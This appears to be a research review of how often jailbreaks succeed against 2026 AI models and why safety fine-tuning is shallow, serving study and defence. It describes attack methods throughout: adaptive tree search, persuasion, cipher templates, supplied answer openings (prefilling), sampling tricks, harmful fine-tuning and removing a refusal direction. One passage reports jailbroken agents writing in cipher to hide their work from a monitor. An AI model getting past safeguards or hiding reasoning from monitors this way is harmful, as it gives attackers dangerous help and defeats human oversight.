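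Some of the disagreement is about what should count as success. For example, Bin Safi had to decide how to label an answer that explains how to protect card data when the request was for help stealing it. That decision and two others about labelling raised one judge's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7% but hardly changed its compliance rate.

Most raters also can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded whether the model tried to comply, so code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes grading easier but leaves out the requests that would be most dangerous if a model answered them correctly. Grading those takes a subject expert, and even an expert can't tell from a jailbroken answer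 alone how much better the model would have done without the jailbreak.

### Ageing test sets and bare models

Many studies reuse the same public sets of harmful requests, and some of these sets were flawed from the start. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, asked for bomb-making instructions. Other sets contained questions that no model could answer or that models answered without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 requests used by Chu and colleagues broke no rule, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine may not be a safety failure, so counting those answers as successful attacks can inflate success rates.

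Even a good set of test prompts goes out of date when companies change their rules, as OpenAI did when it lifted its ban on military uses. The most widely used jailbreak benchmarks also publish their prompts, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes, so developers can train models to refuse them. A falling success rate may then reflect training on the test prompts more than general resistance. Developers can train against published attacks too, and a fixed collection of attacks can't show how well a defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The MLCommons benchmark runs the same requests with and without an attack, which at least separates the effect of the attack from weaknesses the model already had.

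Results also depend on the system tested. Researchers usually send prompts through a developer interface, as *AI Security Leaderboard* does, without the instructions and filters of a finished product. *AI Security Leaderboard* also notes that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, so two tests of the same model can give different results.

Test results for a model and for a product built on it can differ greatly. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), prompt injections made a model leak information in up to 100% of attempts through the developer interface, but none of 48 attempts worked on ChatGPT. The study could not determine why. ChatGPT might, for example, use a different model, stricter instructions or an extra filter. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) also found that models protect users differently depending on the interface. One protective behaviour, which the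 study calls safety confirmation, appeared in none of 30 responses through developer interfaces, although all four models showed it in at least one consumer interface. A test of a bare model is therefore weak evidence about what users of a product can do, although it is good evidence about the model's training.

### The jailbreak tax

A successful attack can still produce a worse answer than the model could normally give, a loss of quality called the *jailbreak tax*. Souly and colleagues found early evidence of it when they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most.

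Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and found a way to measure it without having to grade dangerous answers. They took maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either through a system prompt or through fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, which triggered the refusals the model had already learned. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If *B* is the model's normal accuracy and *U* its accuracy on the jailbroken questions that it didn't refuse, then

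jailbreak tax = (*B* − *U*)/*B*.

The eight attacks differed widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. One in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy on school maths by as much as 92%, while many-shot attacks reduced it only a little. Cancelling the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy at all, so the losses came from the attacks and not from the training or instructions that made the model refuse. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got past refusal more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. There was no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so developers can't judge which attack is more dangerous from success rates alone.

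Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lost less performance when jailbroken, at least among three sizes of Llama 3.1. Anthropic's study of May 2026, by Zhu and colleagues, found the opposite for newer models. Its 28 jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's performance by an average of 33.1%, but that of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 7.7%. The study covered five Claude models and five sets of biology and other science questions. To avoid underestimating what an attacker could get, the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak and the average with one.

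| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

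Most of Opus's loss comes from the cloning test, and its average loss on the other four tests is only about 3.5%. Opus 4.6 did better on every test when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The loss also depends on the attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on safeguard classifiers, reduced Opus's performance by just 2%.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, many of them with ciphers, and a stronger model can decode a cipher more accurately. In the earlier study, by Nikolić and colleagues, the attacks that reduced accuracy most had another model rewrite the prompt, and even a more capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting. The rewriting model was told not to change the question, but it may sometimes have done so anyway.

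Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe. The evidence supports this for questions with short answers, though it comes from one company's models. All the questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and choosing an answer is easier than planning and carrying out a project. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average across all 28 doesn't describe the attacks most likely to work.

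Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40.0% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. When a jailbreak used a cipher, the agent was supposed to keep its work in that cipher to hide it from a monitor, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its steps, depending on the cipher. The researchers had adapted the attacks from single questions without optimising them for agents, so a skilled attacker's jailbreak might reduce the score by much less than 40%.

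## How often do attacks succeed on the models of 2026?

Tests published in 2026 produced very different results, even for the same model. The research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and found none that worked reliably on requests about weapons or hacking. Franco got 620 harmful answers from the same model. The two results are compatible because the tests covered different subjects, used different attacks and defined success differently.

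### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area. In June and July 2026, it tested flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI on 360 requests in five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were openly harmful. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, asked for specific technical details without stating a bad purpose.

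The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code and online forums. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester made another 500 by hand. To save money, the team first tried every attack on a few requests, then ran only the promising attacks on all 72 requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
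|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a statistical lower bound. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that none exists. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the two companies' previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

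The tester's experience made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the hand-built ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Random and hand-built attacks did best in the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the tester seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently.

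FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. It also says the $58 attack works in every area, a broader claim than the full report makes. An attack counted if it was universal in just one area, and none of the 500 hand-built attacks was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The biggest limitation FAR.AI states is that it fixed every attack in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI says such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the test omits the methods most likely to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and some of the chemistry and explosives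 requests might have legitimate uses.

On 600 answers that people had labelled, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely above the passing threshold. Hundreds of attacks passed, so the judge must have missed a smaller share of the successes from strong attacks. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

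### An adaptive attacker against three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* centers on the attacks that FAR.AI left out. Franco's 7,826 requests cover ten categories of harm, including hate speech, fraud, misinformation and child safety as well as cybersecurity. The paper first appeared in June 2026 with results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. Besides fixed disguises and one-shot persuasion, he used tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, reads the target's replies and develops the most promising ones. He counted the whole search for one request as one attempt.

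The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer, according to at least four of the five judge models.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Tree search, only attempts that got a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Persuasion, only attempts that got a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |
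| Both attacks, all attempts | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search worked almost equally well on both. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from declining to answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two models may have answered different prompts. An empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, but Franco didn't send harmless requests, so his results don't measure how much useful work Fable 5 would also have declined.

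The models differed much more clearly under persuasion, even counting only the attempts that got a reply, although Franco used a different attacker model on Fable 5.1.

The models were weak on different subjects. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about developing software exploits. The rates for both Fable models on these subjects were zero or close to it. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). The attacker seldom needed a long search, and just over half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models worked at the first step.

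The figures depend on how many judges have to agree. Fable 5's combined rate of 2.72% would be 4.45% if one judge were enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most resistant model under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped places when only one or two judges had to agree. Franco read some of the answers himself but didn't have people check them on a large scale.

### Why Fable 5 passes one test and fails another

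Fable 5 resists attacks best in the subjects that FAR.AI chose. In Franco's test, only 0.28% of the cybersecurity attempts against it succeeded, compared with 5.15% of those about child safety and over a fifth of those about misinformation, two subjects FAR.AI did not test. Anthropic gives some subjects extra protection. Separate classifiers screen for restricted biology tasks and send flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability but may still answer them. Anthropic describes similar classifiers for cybersecurity.

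The two tests also have very different thresholds for success. Opus 4.8 is the clearer example, because it was weak in a subject that both tests covered. Tree search got it to give harmful answers to 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in that area. That rate is far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Tree search also writes a new prompt for each request, so even a high success rate wouldn't give the attacker a reusable prompt.

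Where the two teams used similar attacks on Fable 5, their results agree. Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked, and none of FAR.AI's fixed attacks was universal. The successes came from attacks that the leaderboard doesn't include.

Which result matters more depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a single piece of disinformation needs only one success, so a success rate of a few per cent is enough if they keep trying. Building a weapon would require correct help with many connected questions, so whether attackers can find a universal jailbreak is the better measure of that danger.

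### Benchmarks and contests at the end of 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. Gray Swan tests them with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It has results for 54 models. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

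Gray Swan also runs public contests with prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymous models, and 2.8% of the messages broke one. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, but they averaged about 133 breaks each. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe either these participants or the unsuccessful majority well.

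A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this in its Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the first. It draws on four public tests and a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about what a model should refuse. But the score alone doesn't show how often jailbreaks work, because a model can also raise it by answering more harmless requests.

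Some models comply with dangerous requests without any jailbreak. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, chose 735 such requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents, with tools but no internet connection. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Compliance ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs.

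Arena ran each request five times, and the average model complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, about half the share expected if the runs were independent. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took an action before finally refusing. A test that grades only the final text would miss those cases.

Tests of consumer chatbots are rarer. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, but the GAO's testers later obtained information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a first refusal from a consumer chatbot is weak evidence of safety.

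### How long a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures a model's resistance by how long its own experts need to jailbreak it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) reported that his AISI team had jailbroken every model it had tested. The team looks for jailbreaks that get a model to give accurate help with harmful projects over many exchanges, which is harder than getting one harmful reply.

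The time a successful attack takes has risen sharply in some cases. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

Davies calls working time a rough measure. It depends on who does the testing and whether a known attack works, and two models can't establish a trend for the whole industry. The testers had also become more skilled, which would make the later model look easier to break than the earlier team would have found it. The seven-hour figure is now a year old. FAR.AI's researchers wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards had since become much more robust, though still imperfect.

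### System cards and testing before release

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate evaluations for fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks.

In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance declined and that it then adjusted where both models refuse high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz says this partly mitigated the problem.

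Shortly before the release, outside testers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a related weakness. They asked the model for help evading the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions with and without the biological classifiers around the model. Without them, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous test models had refused them all. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that such help could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

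SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. These were plain requests, so the figures aren't jailbreak success rates. With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request throughout the assessment, so someone who tested only the complete system would have seen no change.

Results can also change after release, so any figure for a hosted model needs a date. SecureBio repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) warns that a model can respond differently on different days. Most models' scores were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to answering 57%.

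### The results side by side

| Source | Attack and subject | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Fixed attacks; weapons and cyberattacks | Universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attacks | Grok 4.5: 448; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 249; Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 |
| Franco | Tree search and persuasion; ten categories of harm | Successful attempts | Fable 5: 2.72%; Opus 4.8: 5.76%; Fable 5.1: 8.19% |
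| Gray Swan, benchmarks | Single- and multi-turn jailbreaks; chemical and biological weapons | Chance of success per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% and 2.9%; Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% and 6.2% |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Human attackers | Successful messages | 0.3% to 11.4% by model |
| Davies | Expert attackers | Time to a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| 凤凰网, on Arena's test | Plain requests to agents; cyberattacks, fraud and privacy | Runs in which the agent complied | 3.6% to 44.2% by model |

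The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. Franco's study counts a whole search as one attempt, while Gray Swan's contest counts each message, and the requests differ in how much harm an answer could do. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

The order of models within each row is more informative, especially where separate tests agree. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for OpenAI's flagships. In Gray Swan's tests, chemical weapons attacks succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, and biological weapons attacks twice as often. Cisco's tests of slightly older models also found Gemini much easier to jailbreak than GPT. The three teams used different attacks and model versions, so the gap between the two companies is probably real.

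### What explains the spread

More capable models were slightly more resistant to attack in a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Davies analyzed the contest data using scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, as the measure of capability. R² was only 0.097, so a straight line through the data explains less than 10% of the variation in resistance, a correlation of about 0.31.

The exam is an imperfect measure, as Davies acknowledges, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found a closer relationship, but its typical curve excluded models with unusually heavy safety training. Those exceptions fit Davies's explanation that resistance depends mainly on how much a developer invests in it, for example in classifiers or extra training. When his team tested the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes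 to break and others about five hours.

FAR.AI also credits effort, attributing the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Outsiders can't see what each company spends, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect, but changes between model versions support it. Hand-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four areas stayed similar or rose. If general intelligence were the main cause, resistance should have improved in every area. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 were also less resistant than earlier models in at least some tests.

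Effort probably also explains most of the difference between subjects. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, and he attributes the gap to targeted investment. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that users post harmful answers from its new model. Open-weight models show a smaller gap between subjects. In Arena's test, they complied with 18.9% of requests about fraud and 11.6% of requests about cyberattacks.

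Open weights lower resistance further. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. However, someone with the weights can remove a model's safety training directly, so that figure is weak evidence about black-box attacks. Even when comparisons use only prompts, differences in safety classifiers can affect the results. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can run an open model the same way, but a gap in scores may come from the missing classifiers as well as from weaker training. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in a recent comparison of AI agents. However, one open model, Inkling 2 Small,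 complied in only 3.6% of Arena's runs, less than a tenth of the rate for the weakest open model in the same test.

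## What does safety fine-tuning change, and what does it leave in place?

Safety fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to give each answer. It leaves in place most of what the model learned in pretraining, including dangerous knowledge, so a jailbreak doesn't have to supply that knowledge. In the open models that researchers have examined most closely, the training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and a model that gets past those words without refusing often goes on to comply.

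### How much knowledge remains

Some of the best evidence is how little further training it takes to undo refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests before the extra training, 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six.

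A hundred examples can't contain the information needed to answer 330 requests on such varied subjects, so the model must have had most of it already. A black-box attacker can't carry out this attack because it requires changing the weights, but the result shows that safety training had left that information in place.

GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, not whether they were correct. On tests of ability, which give some evidence of correctness, jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of their normal performance. For Opus, this included virology and biosecurity, where a developer would have the most reason to want knowledge removed.

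The training objective provides little incentive to remove knowledge from the model. A refusal receives the same reward whether or not the model could have answered, and the penalty for moving away from the earlier model discourages large changes. Removing knowledge about toxic chemicals would also worsen the model's answers to harmless chemistry questions.

Teaching a model to refuse does not remove its knowledge, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge needs another method. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

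### Measuring the change token by token

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, so researchers can compare the tuned model with its base model at every position. Let *x* be the request and *y* an answer, and let *s*ₖ be everything that comes before the answer's *k*-th token, meaning *x* and the first *k* − 1 tokens of *y*. The tuned model π and the base model π₀ each give a probability to every possible next token *v*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them at position *k* is

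*D*ₖ = Σᵥ π(*v* | *s*ₖ) log[π(*v* | *s*ₖ) / π₀(*v* | *s*ₖ)].

It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when the tuned model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. At the first position, the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 5% and the tuned model gives it 95%. With natural logarithms, *D*₁ is 0.95 log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. Now suppose that after 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the base model gives the refusal token 1% and the tuned model gives it 2%. The divergence there is about 0.004, so the two models' predictions are almost the same at that point.

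Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests, then calculated *D*ₖ along those answers for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They call this *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training changes the base model's output mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal.

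Refusals also began very uniformly. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock openings, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single one.

The researchers then tested how much such an opening can do alone. They gave the harmful requests to the base models, which had no safety training, and began each answer with the first words of a refusal. The Llama base model had given harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without those words, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Adding them cut the rates to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the wording. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers start.

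"Shallow" is a matter of degree, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after a standard form of preference training and 9.0 after a version that trained the model in stages. The standard method did affect tokens beyond the opening, but much more weakly than the staged version.

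### Why a model that has begun to comply tends to continue

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the answer starts in a compliant way multiplied by the probability that it then continues. If *h* is a harmful answer, *h*₁ its first token and *h*₍₂₊₎ the rest,

π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₍₂₊₎ | *x*, *h*₁).

Safety training can make harmful answers rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts to comply. Suppose a base model starts to comply with 60% of harmful requests and then continues 80% of the time, so 48% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, only 0.08% of answers are harmful. The model would pass most tests that use plain requests, but an attacker who gets past the first token would still have an 80% chance of getting a harmful answer.

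Ordinary safety training rarely corrects the second factor because it rarely includes situations where that factor matters. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing example answers don't naturally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

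The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Over a whole answer, it equals the sum of the token-by-token divergences, averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model. Those answers rarely begin with a harmful opening, so the positions that follow one hardly count in the average. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent the model from changing at those positions, but nothing in the objective pushes it to change there either, so its pretrained behavior remains.

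To test how strong those habits were, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the beginning of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. Even after 40 tokens, the model did not continue harmfully in 43% of cases, so its safety training, or some other tendency, had some influence later in the answer.

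An attacker can exploit this weakness without supplying the opening. Machine-found strings are usually chosen to make an agreeing first phrase more likely. Varying how randomly the model picks its tokens can also produce an unusual opening, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat this alone led to harmful answers for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Both methods raise the first factor in the formula, and once the model has produced such an opening, it is likely to continue with a harmful answer.

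### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues propose training the model on the situation that ordinary training leaves out, in which a harmful answer has already begun. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came straight after the request, as usual, and in the rest it came after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* drawn at random from 1 to 100. The model had to learn to stop partway and refuse, even though the resulting text reads oddly.

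To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests *x*′ with the answers *y*′ that the original model had given. The training minimised

0.2 × E[−log π(*r* | *x*, *h*₍≤ₖ₎)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(*y*′ | *x*′)],

where *h*₍≤ₖ₎ means the first *k* tokens of *h*. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after a harmful beginning, and the second falls as the model reproduces its old harmless answers.

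After this training, the divergence from the base model was much larger at later positions. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-found suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-found suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
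| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. The comparison doesn't directly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

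The first two rows are the least surprising, since the model had practised recovering from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. The other rows are a better test, because the training included no suffixes or unusual sampling. Suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so a shallow effect probably wasn't the only reason they had worked before. All of these attacks existed before the remedy, so the results are weak evidence about how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

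A separate experiment tested whether the opening tokens matter as much as the theory predicts. The researchers again fine-tuned the original model on harmful examples, but heavily penalised changes to its predictions for the first five tokens. Attacks then succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but less. Training the model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries improved almost as much. These results are strong evidence that the model's refusals depended on the first few tokens.

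### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the supplied opening

Two years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, still had the same weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested it for FAR.AI and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. The attack worked in every subject area they tested.

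The formula predicts this contrast for a model whose training mainly changed the first factor. But the test measured behaviour, not the divergence at each token. A supplied opening can also affect how the model interprets the request, so its success doesn't prove that the opening tokens are the only weak point. The result also doesn't contradict Moonshot's statement that it cut the model's hacking skills, because a compliance rate doesn't measure how skilled the model's help was.

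Kimi isn't an isolated case. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 179 clearly harmful requests. They tried 23 kinds of supplied opening, with five versions of each, and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer strongly harmful. For comparison, they sent each request 115 times without an opening.

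Every model was vulnerable. On five of the six large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. When all the openings could be tried, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model. Repeating the plain request was usually much less effective, although DeepSeek-R1 eventually gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests that way. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

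An attacker who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer, and some hosted services allow this too. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official interface to supply an opening that worked on 99.6% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Anthropic no longer allows *prefilling*, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, on its recent models. It once recommended the feature to customers who wanted answers in a fixed format, though its older documentation says that prefilling didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, says that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling through Anthropic's own interface or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Removing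 the feature blocks the most direct attack but doesn't change the model's training, so an input that leads the model to write a compliant opening itself could still exploit the same weakness.

### What refusal looks like inside a model

Work on models' internal states gives another reason to think refusal is separable from knowledge. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction from the internal states of open chat models, throughout the network. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then began to answer them. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions.

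The first test shows that refusal needed the direction, and the second shows that the direction was enough to cause refusal. If a model's internal state has 4,096 numbers, removing one direction leaves 4,095 independent directions unchanged, so most of what the state represents can survive. A black-box attacker can't edit these states directly, but Ball and colleagues found that suffixes added to a prompt can affect the same mechanism.

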